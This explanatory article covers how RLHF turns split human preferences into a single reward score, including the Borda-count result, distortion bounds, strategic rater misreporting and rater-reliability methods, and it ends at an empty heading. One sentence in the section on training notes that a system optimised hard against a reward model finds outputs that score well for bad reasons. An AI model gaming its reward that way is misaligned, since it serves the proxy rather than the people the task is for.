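# Modelling the distribution of human preferences instead of a single majority label

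## How human judgements become a training signal

Modelling the distribution of human preferences means predicting how opinions of an AI system's output vary across people. For example, a model might predict that 60% of a population would choose one poster and 40% another, whereas the usual practice is to keep only the majority choice. The subject is part of machine learning and draws on statistics and voting theory. It matters in practice because developers train many AI systems on human judgements of which output is better, and people disagree.

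The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a way to train systems on goals that are hard to specify. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages that follow a language model's first training on text. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers also use the check as the reward. For other tasks they use human comparisons, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder (Lambert, *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book).

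### How raters compare outputs

A rater sees a request (the prompt) and two outputs, and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date, and the rater prefers this answer. The rater can more or less settle this comparison by checking who is president, but has no similar fact to check when judging which of two posters has the better mood.

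Projects collect these judgements in different ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons with little effort. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several pictures and log the one they select, according to the chapter on preference data in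 Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen output. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert notes that the researchers reduced these ratings to a plain choice between the two answers before training on them.

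### Turning choices into scores

The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the score. Developers usually make one from a pretrained language model by swapping the last layer, which predicts the next word, for a layer that returns a single number. The scores should predict what raters choose. The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives the chance that output A beats output B as a logistic function of the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

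$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points estimates the chance of winning. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues note that, in statistical terms, comparisons can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level.

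During fitting, the reward model scores both outputs in each comparison, and the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the output that the rater chose. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a higher probability gives a smaller loss. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on a pair and all their votes go into the data. The loss for that pair is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.6, which means a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes training for image generators as moving the predicted win rates towards those observed among people. So the Bradley–Terry formula does not by itself discard a split vote on a single pair. Problems arise when one set of scores has to fit many pairs at once. Under ideal conditions, the scores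 then rank outputs by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a quantity known in voting theory as the Borda count.

### Training a model to score well

In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. For each prompt, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward, which makes it much simpler than a game of chess or Atari, where rewards arrive over many moves.

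A reward model is only an approximation, and a system that trains hard against it will find outputs that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Training maximises

$$\text{average score} \; - \; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs. The same objective serves for images. There the prompt is a description, the output is a picture, and the reference is a pretrained diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

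### What the developer keeps of the votes

Ten people compare posters A and B, and six choose A. A developer can record the result in three forms, and the literature is not always clear about which form is meant.

The crudest is the majority label: A wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research from the side of voting theory, report that many prominent deployments reduce the votes to a majority label on purpose and treat the rest as noise. The effect on training is easy to work out. If the data contain only "A wins", the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, and nothing in the label stops the gap at 0.41. A poster that won six to four looks just like one that won ten to nil. (Reducing one rater's eight-point answer to a plain choice is a different loss. It removes the strength of that person's preference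 but leaves the split between people intact.)

If six of ten raters prefer A to B, the vote share preserves the 0.6, while a majority label records only that A won. Halpern and colleagues define the vote share as the probability that a person drawn at random from the population prefers A to B, so ten votes only estimate it. When ratings are expensive, each pair may be rated by only one person. The label is then one randomly drawn person's preference, and a model can recover the vote share only by pooling many similar pairs.

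The fullest form is a record of how each person voted. In Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), *When Personalization Meets Reality*, each entry holds the prompt, the preferred output, the rejected output and the rater's identity. Suppose a second pair of posters also splits six to four. The vote shares are identical whether the same four people were outvoted both times or a different four were outvoted the second time, and only the record distinguishes the two cases. The paper uses such records to count how often each rater agreed with the majority, which vote shares alone cannot show. Agreement ranged from 81% to 87% among five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and from 33% to 93% in a dataset of eight simulated users, so one simulated user disagreed with the majority about two times in three.

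### Three things called "the distribution"

Writers also use "the distribution of preferences" to mean quite different things. One is the distribution of votes on a pair of outputs. If there are no ties, a single number describes it, the share of votes for one of the outputs.

A model can also learn the distribution of scores that different people give to one output. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the score as a function of the output and of other facts, such as who is judging, so one output has many scores. The share of votes an output wins does not determine these scores. Suppose ten people compare two posters, A and B, and all of them give B 5 out of 10. If six people give A 6 and the other four give it 1, A wins 60% of the votes with an average score of 4. If the six give it 9 and the four give it 4, A still wins 60%,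 but its average is 7. A developer who is worried about outputs that some people detest needs the scores. Plain comparisons do not provide them directly, because they show which output a person prefers but not by how much.

If people prefer poster A to poster B by 60–40, a model trained on their votes generally won't produce posters like A 60% of the time. At the exact optimum of the objective above, the trained model's probability for an output is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's score. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, and A's score is higher by 0.41, the gap that matches a 60–40 vote. The trained model then produces A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 69% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 98% with $\beta = 0.1$. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that when the penalty is weak, a small difference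 in score can shift a large amount of probability. A reward model that is exactly right about the vote share can therefore still lead to a system that almost never produces what 40% of people would choose.

### Where the spread may come from

Raters can differ for several reasons. They may have different tastes. The request may be ambiguous, so that two raters interpret it differently when they judge the outputs. A rater may be careless or tired, or may answer the same question differently a week later. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted real disagreements into ten categories, including underspecified tasks, matters of style and annotation errors.

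Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model. The rater's identity is an obvious example, and the rater's instructions are another. One public dataset combines comparisons from raters who judged helpfulness with comparisons from raters who judged harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture must fit both without information about which criterion each rater used. Random mistakes also count as hidden context. Christiano and colleagues accounted for these directly by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference between the clips.

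The agreement rate, the figure that papers most often report, doesn't show whether raters disagree because of taste, ambiguity or inattention, or how their disagreement is spread across pairs. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two raters would agree about that often if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. These two situations call for different reward models.

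### Two meanings of "distributional reinforcement learning"

Distributional reinforcement learning, in the strict sense, is a family of algorithms that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) brought to prominence in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. A standard algorithm estimates the average reward that will follow an action. Theirs estimates the whole distribution, so it can distinguish an action that always earns 5 from one that earns 0 or 10 with equal chance. They tested it on Atari games without human raters, and the spread in reward came from chance in the game and in the player's own moves. *DisPPO*, a method presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, applies the idea to language models by predicting a range of future results for a half-finished answer. The idea connects to human preferences because RLHF usually has one reward per episode. If that reward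 is the score given by a randomly chosen rater, the distribution of future reward is the distribution of scores that people give the output.

People also use the phrase loosely, for training a language model to give a distribution in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write several candidate answers in one response and, in one version, to attach a probability to each. For a patient with fever who is coughing blood, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. Each probability is the model's estimate that the answer is correct, not a vote share. The training algorithm is an ordinary one that maximises average reward. A system can use either technique without the other. For example, it can learn the full distribution of reward and still give one answer every time.

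From here on, *distributional reinforcement learning* means learning the distribution of future reward, and *multi-answer reinforcement learning* means training a language model to write several candidate answers in one response, with or without probabilities.

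## What a single score hides

People can value the same poster very differently, but a reward model has to give it one score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model therefore combines many people's values into a single number, even if the developer never chose a rule for doing so. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which rule the fitting uses and when it gives results a developer would not want.

### Votes without their context

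The utility of an output, written $u(a, z)$, is its value to a particular rater in a particular situation. Here $a$ is the output and $z$ is the hidden context, which can include even the day of the week. The rater picks the output with the higher utility. The reward model isn't given $z$, so it can learn at most the vote share, which averages the choices over all raters and situations.

Their example is a company that trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college, using customers' ratings of which answers are helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers without it, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most users, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college. With invented numbers, suppose that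 mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for each of 80 students and 20 points better for each of 20 others. The students would vote 80–20 against mentioning it, although mentioning it would make the answer 3.2 points better per student on average.

### Three posters

To see what the fit does, suppose 100 people judge three posters. Sixty of them value A at 6, B at 1 and C at 5, and the other forty value A at 0, B at 9 and C at 5.

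| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60 people | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Utility to 40 people | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Average utility | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0 |

A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each by 60–40. For the Borda count, Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare each output with itself and count that as one half, so A's average is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.57. The reward model ranks A first, even though A has the lowest average utility of the three.

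Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores always follow the order of the Borda counts, given unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any output. The proof is short. The loss is lowest when, for each output $a$, the win rates that the model predicts add up to the win rates in the votes:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

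Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of votes for $a$ over $b$. The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of outputs. The left-hand side rises with $r_a$, and it is the same function for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a solution exists and leaves the order unchanged.)

For the posters, the fitted scores predict that A gets 63% of the vote against B and 57% against C. These add up to 120%, the same total as two votes of 60%. No set of scores can reproduce all three votes exactly. A 60–40 vote needs a gap of 0.41 between two scores, so if A were that far above C and C that far above B, the scores would predict a 69–31 vote between A and B.

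The fit is still only about three points off on each pair. A Bradley–Terry model that learns from all the votes still shows that these contests were close, which majority labels would have hidden. Neither approach captures how much each person cares. Suppose a developer trains an image generator on the fitted scores, starting from a reference model that produces the three posters equally often. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), the trained generator produces A 93% of the time. Training lowers the average utility of its output from 4.3 to 3.7.

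### When the fitted order matches the average

The reward model's order often matches average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it will, under a technical condition that excludes some odd distributions, if people's departures from the average are independent from one output to the next and have the same distribution for every output. Careless raters fit this description fairly well, since their errors average out if each of them misjudges every poster by a random amount. Differences in taste fit it less well. In the example, everyone agrees about C, but people disagree strongly about A and B, and those who like A are exactly those who dislike B.

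A reward model can rank an output with a lower average first even when the majority prefers the output with the higher average in every pair. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of people value output D at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Output E is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and F is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority prefers D to both E and F, and E to F. But E beats F by 90–10, which lifts E's Borda count to 0.60, just above D's 0.57. The reward model therefore ranks E first, although E's average is less than half of D's.

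Borda count can overrule a majority in this way even when utilities are not involved. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue above red and red above green, while the other two rank red above green and green above blue. Red wins the Borda count 7 to 6, although a majority ranks blue first. If green were removed, blue would win 3 to 2.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that under mild assumptions RLHF does follow the majority on every pair. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), their condition is that each comparison has a single evaluator. But following the majority does not ensure a high average. The fitted scores of the three posters agree with the majority on every pair and still rank the poster with the lowest average first.

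Training on pooled votes may also make outputs bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda-like aggregation could be one reason some models feel like "the safe average". *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one third of users strongly favour long summaries, one third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count, with only about 50.3% of the vote against each of the others. In the poster example, by contrast, C is everyone's second choice and has the highest average, yet it loses to A. Judged by average utility, then, Borda count can favour a compromise too much or too little, depending on how strongly people feel.

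### Why more votes do not help

Suppose the forty people valued poster A at 4 instead of 0. They would still rank B first, C second and A last, so every vote would stay the same. But the averages would now be 5.2 for A, 4.2 for B and 5.0 for C, and the reward model's order would be right. The developer can't tell from the votes which of the two populations is real.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general with two outputs. The first is worth 0 to everyone. In one case, the second is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, an average of +1. In the other case, it is worth 1 and −3, an average of −1. Both cases give a 50–50 vote, so any algorithm that learns only from comparisons must return the same ranking in both and get at least one of them wrong, however many votes it has. The same limit applies to their own remedy, a reward model that outputs a distribution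 of scores, because it also learns from comparisons.

In that proof people always choose what they value more. Real people are less consistent, which could in principle show how strongly they feel. Someone who picks A over B 95% of the time presumably feels more strongly than someone who picks it 55% of the time. But a developer can use this only by seeing the same person choose repeatedly. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous votes do not identify average utility even when each person chooses with Bradley–Terry randomness. They also find that knowing the same person cast two of the votes is enough for an approximate correction.

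A single score hides the most when the vote is close. Two outputs get equal scores whether nobody cares which one they see or half the population loves the first and hates the second while the other half feels the reverse. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found equal scores for the two answers in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Those scores came from one rating process, though, and do not measure a population's opinion. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the score hides how much better the winner is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an answer that corrects an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice. Both would win almost every vote, so the Bradley–Terry model treats them as equally large improvements.

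### What the Borda result takes for granted

The proof assumes that raters see every pair equally often. If they do not, the scores follow a Borda count in which comparisons with common opponents count for more, so the choice of opponents can determine which output ranks first. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which half the people value three outputs at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second output ranks above the first when the third makes up 2% of the outputs in the comparisons, but below it when the third makes up 4%. The ranking changes even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

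They also tried the calculation on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as competing outputs and estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. Borda count put the third answer on the scale first, though it was each group's second or third choice. Average utility put "not at all likely" first. The Borda winner also changed when they moderately varied how often each answer appeared as an opponent. They picked this question as an illustration and report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. The problem is therefore plausible in real opinion data, but these examples don't show how often it affects an AI system.

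The other large assumption is that the reward model can give any output any score. Borda count ranks A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B, but this guarantee can fail when the reward model is less flexible. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed this for scores that are a linear function of an output's features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer. In the polynomial construction, two groups of voters disagree on every pair but one, and the two outputs in that pair are nearly identical. That pair adds little to the loss, so the model ranks it wrongly to fit the disputed pairs better. Hollender and Kraiczy tailor the outputs to the model's weaknesses, so the result does not mean that large reward models routinely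 rank outputs against a unanimous preference. They also show that, under idealised conditions, a linear model can recover the guarantee if the feature differences between compared outputs are spread evenly across all directions.

### A reason to vote dishonestly

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same problem. The forty people in the poster example like B best, but honest voting gives them A, which they value at 0. If they all claim to prefer C to B, C beats B by 100–0, its Borda count rises to 0.63, and it overtakes A. The forty then get a poster they value at 5. This works only if more than twenty of them lie. In this example the lie also raises average utility. But if the other sixty expect this and claim to prefer B to C, A comes first again.

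*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods that other researchers designed for raters with diverse preferences. Neither is strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. For one of the methods, the paper shows that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, reduce average utility almost to nothing by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

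A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory. In the form that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. They propose a compromise that uses the median of the raters' estimated rewards and is approximately strategyproof under additional assumptions.

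This proves what could happen, but it isn't evidence that raters do it. A contractor who labels a few hundred pairs has little to gain and could hardly predict the effect. An organised group of users who rate answers inside a product is a more realistic concern.

### How much average utility can training lose?

The three posters show that a loss is possible but not how large it can get. Voting theorists measure this with distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method picks, in the worst possible population. For the posters alone, the ratio is 5.0/3.6, or about 1.4. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that, with no assumptions about utilities, no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion, and with many voters the best randomised rule picks a winner uniformly at random.

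Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get more useful results by assuming that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses with some randomness. The chance of picking one output over another follows a Bradley–Terry formula in which a constant, here called $s$, multiplies the gap in that person's utilities. At $s = 5$, someone picks the better output 73% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 99% of the time when it is 1. If no penalty ties the trained model to the reference model, RLHF ends up at the output with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit on its distortion that grows with the square of $s$ and equals 6.4 at $s = 5$. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lower the limit to

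$$s \, \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

This is about 5.1 at $s = 5$, and it holds for any number of outputs. In the worst case, people get about a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues show that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many outputs, every method has a distortion of at least half that formula, or about 2.5 at $s = 5$. In their example, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special output and nothing from the others. The majority gets a tiny utility from every output except the special one. The group sizes are set so that every vote is 50–50, and no method can find the special output except by luck.

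The penalty for leaving the reference model can make distortion much worse. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a third output, C, and rarely compare A with B. The scores of A and B then reflect how often each beats C. If the reference model almost never produces C, the penalty prevents the trained model from favoring C. The choice is then between A and B, and their scores are a poor guide to it. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can grow exponentially with $s$ in this case.

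Earlier work left open what happens when the compared outputs come from the same distribution as the reference model's outputs. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that RLHF can then produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This makes the exponential result much less convincing as a description of ordinary practice. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on outputs of the model they are about to train, instead of reusing votes on another model's outputs.

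Average utility can suffer even when there is only one judge. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a judge who never makes a mistake and a language model that cannot fully tell its prompts apart. The model has to use one strategy for a whole group of prompts, such as checking every step or answering directly. The prompts then take the place of voters, and the judge's comparisons show which strategy does better on each prompt but not by how much. Whatever the training method, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. A developer therefore could not remove the problem by finding raters who agree with one another.

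### Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Average utility has been the standard throughout. It treats a 9 from one person as worth the same as a 9 from another, but the forty people who love poster B may simply use more of the scale. If we rescale each person's values so that their least favourite poster gets 0 and their favourite gets 1, A averages 0.60, B 0.40 and C 0.70. C still comes first, but A and B swap places. If people always choose what they value more, we can't tell from their comparisons which scale is right, because rescaling a person's values doesn't change their choices.

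An average also gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly. If one of the forty valued B at 1,000 instead of 9, B's average would rise from 4.2 to about 14 and B would come first, even though no votes had changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

Borda count caps each person's influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for an output with its percentile among all the outputs, then averaging the percentiles. The forty people rank A last, so they have the same effect on its score whether they mildly dislike it or detest it. This is bad for the low-income students in the college example, but it protects everyone else from being outweighed by a few people with extreme preferences. Borda count also makes a comparability assumption, because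 it gives one step in the ranking the same weight for every person.

Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for averaging. Adding 100 to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. Choices alone therefore can't determine which option maximises the utility of the worst-off person. They show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. But in their Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently have larger utility gaps between options, so equal weights still give a decisive rater more influence than a hesitant one.

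Whitfill and Slocum tried money as a common scale. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five raters stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing between the two. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This is partly unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on any amounts, but it shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal that the choices lack.

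Measuring preferences in money does not make them comparable between people, because a rich person may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. This removes the effect of income differences, but also any real difference in how much people care. A developer who wants to serve a whole population would have to defend this adjustment as fair to the raters, but Whitfill and Slocum do not have to, because their stated aim is to serve the developer's preferences.

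## Collecting ratings and telling taste from error

Whatever rule a developer uses to combine people's preferences, the ratings have to show how those preferences are spread. Many public datasets cannot show this for any single comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset with two well-known ones, both of which had only one rater per prompt. Measuring a vote share takes several raters on the same pair, and they should come from a population that the developer has chosen and can describe. It also helps to know which votes came from the same person, and to have each person judge a few pairs twice. The developer has to fund all of this from one budget.

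### How many raters a pair needs

Suppose 60% of a population prefers poster A to poster B, and $n$ randomly chosen people vote. The standard error of their vote share is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n}$, which is 0.22 with 5 raters, 0.15 with 10 and 0.07 with 50. The majority of a five-person panel prefers B 32% of the time, and even with 51 people this happens 7% of the time. Small panels can also miss the disagreement completely, since three raters are unanimous 28% of the time and five raters 9% of the time.

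Finding out which side has the majority can take hundreds of votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) puts the number at about $2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the true share and 50%. The constant matches a 90% chance of detecting the majority at the usual 5% significance level. A 60–40 split therefore takes about 263 votes, and a 56–44 split about 731. The paper tests which of two models people prefer, so its votes can come from many prompts, whereas for one pair of posters every vote would have to be on that pair.

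Training does not need a precise vote share for every pair. One vote on each of 1,000 pairs costs about as much as ten votes on each of 100, and a reward model that pools similar pairs can learn from either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points to theoretical work in which, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling more items is better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough. But checking a predicted vote share for a particular pair takes many votes on that pair. A developer with limited money could therefore buy one or two votes on most training pairs and dozens on each pair in a smaller test set.

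### When more raters stop helping

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured how quickly extra raters stop improving a model. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a small language model on 2,179 of the pairs with soft labels, which are training targets that keep the vote shares. These came from random subsets of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 raters, or from all 100. Each subset size had 25 runs, with five random starts for the model and five draws of raters.

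Kohli then tested the models on 467 new pairs, measuring how far the predicted vote shares were from the actual ones (the KL divergence) and whether the models were most uncertain on the pairs that divided people most. For each number of raters, the table shows the improvement as a percentage, where 0% is the result of training on majority labels and 100% is the result of training on all 100 votes.

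| Raters per item | Matching the vote shares | Finding the contested items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The distance measure depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few raters are enough to estimate fairly well. Finding contested items also depends on the shares of the less popular answers, and three raters give little information about those.

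Soft labels do more than make a model less confident. Label smoothing also lowers confidence, at no extra cost, by taking a fixed part of the probability from the majority answer and spreading it evenly over all the options. With 30% smoothing, every item in this task gets a target of 80–10–10, however people voted. Kohli tried five strengths. The best closed more than half of the gap between majority and soft labels in matching vote shares, but none helped the model find contested items. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, against 0.49 with majority labels and 0.64 with soft labels. The strongest smoothing beat soft labels on the most contested third of items but more than doubled the error on the clearest third. Smoothing can therefore reduce general overconfidence, but a developer who wants to know which posters divide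 people has to pay for the votes.

The exact thresholds may not carry over to other tasks. A smaller test on 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated safe or unsafe showed the same pattern with different numbers. Three raters gave 90% of the improvement on vote shares and 62% on finding contested items. Every run used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, so a project with only ten raters per item might do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

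### Why it matters who cast each vote

Suppose five people each judge 20 pairs of posters, each with one minimalist and one ornate design, and each person always picks the same style. If the developer's 100 votes were independent, a 60% share for minimalist posters would have a standard error of 0.05. But the votes reflect only five opinions, so the standard error is 0.22. The developer can detect this only if each vote is linked to a persistent rater identifier.

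Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings. They simulated one model that matched the human ratings and another with 30% of its responses randomly altered, then tested how many ratings it took to tell the two apart. In one dataset, people had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together.

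They also looked at 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Comparing the models on the full spread of ratings took 1,000 ratings and worked best with 100 raters on each of ten conversations, while comparing them on majority labels took 5,000 ratings. The first result favours more raters per item, whereas the theoretical work favours more items. These findings are compatible because the right allocation depends on whether the developer wants to know who wins or how opinion is spread.

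Rater identifiers take little space to store, but they carry a privacy risk, especially when the data link them to a person's beliefs and background. They are also of little use if each person casts only a few votes.

### Disagreement as unreliability

A plain majority vote gives all raters the same weight, even though some are more careful or better informed than others. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) address this with a method that goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true result $t$, which can be a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, a table whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that the rater answers $k$ when the truth is $t$. The matrix can capture a rater's habits, such as calling everything a tie, as well as their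 accuracy.

The method alternates between two steps. Given the current matrices, it estimates the truth for each pair from the votes $y_j$:

$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how common result $t$ is overall. The method then re-estimates each rater's matrix by counting how often the rater gave each answer, weighted by the current probability that each result is the true one. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. A rater's reliability is the average of the matrix's diagonal, which holds the chances of answering correctly. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

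Huang and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several raters per comparison. HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so they treated ratings in the same list position as coming from the same person. They combined the method with three training methods and two language models, and it raised 32 of 36 benchmark scores. With direct preference optimization on MultiPref, for example, one model's win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. This is good evidence that the method helps when the goal is a single model that does well on general benchmarks. But those benchmarks give only an overall win rate, so they cannot show whether some group of users ended up worse off. The method also drops ties from training, and it raised the share of MultiPref pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%. Many of these may be the pairs that people disagree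 about.

### Disagreement as information

Zhang and colleagues studied the same two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. The researchers read samples of these cases and judged that style, complexity or an underspecified request had played a part in more than 75% of them. The length of the answer was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or minded less, were a factor in 14% and 24%. (A case could have several causes.)

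Two people can want answers of different lengths without either being unreliable, and a model that averages away their disagreement loses real information about what its users want. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out high-disagreement examples, and Zhang and colleagues could study them only because the dataset's creators supplied the individual votes. However, Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the answers. A difference in length gives raters a reason to disagree, but it doesn't prove that a particular rater was paying attention.

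### How a minority comes to look like bad raters

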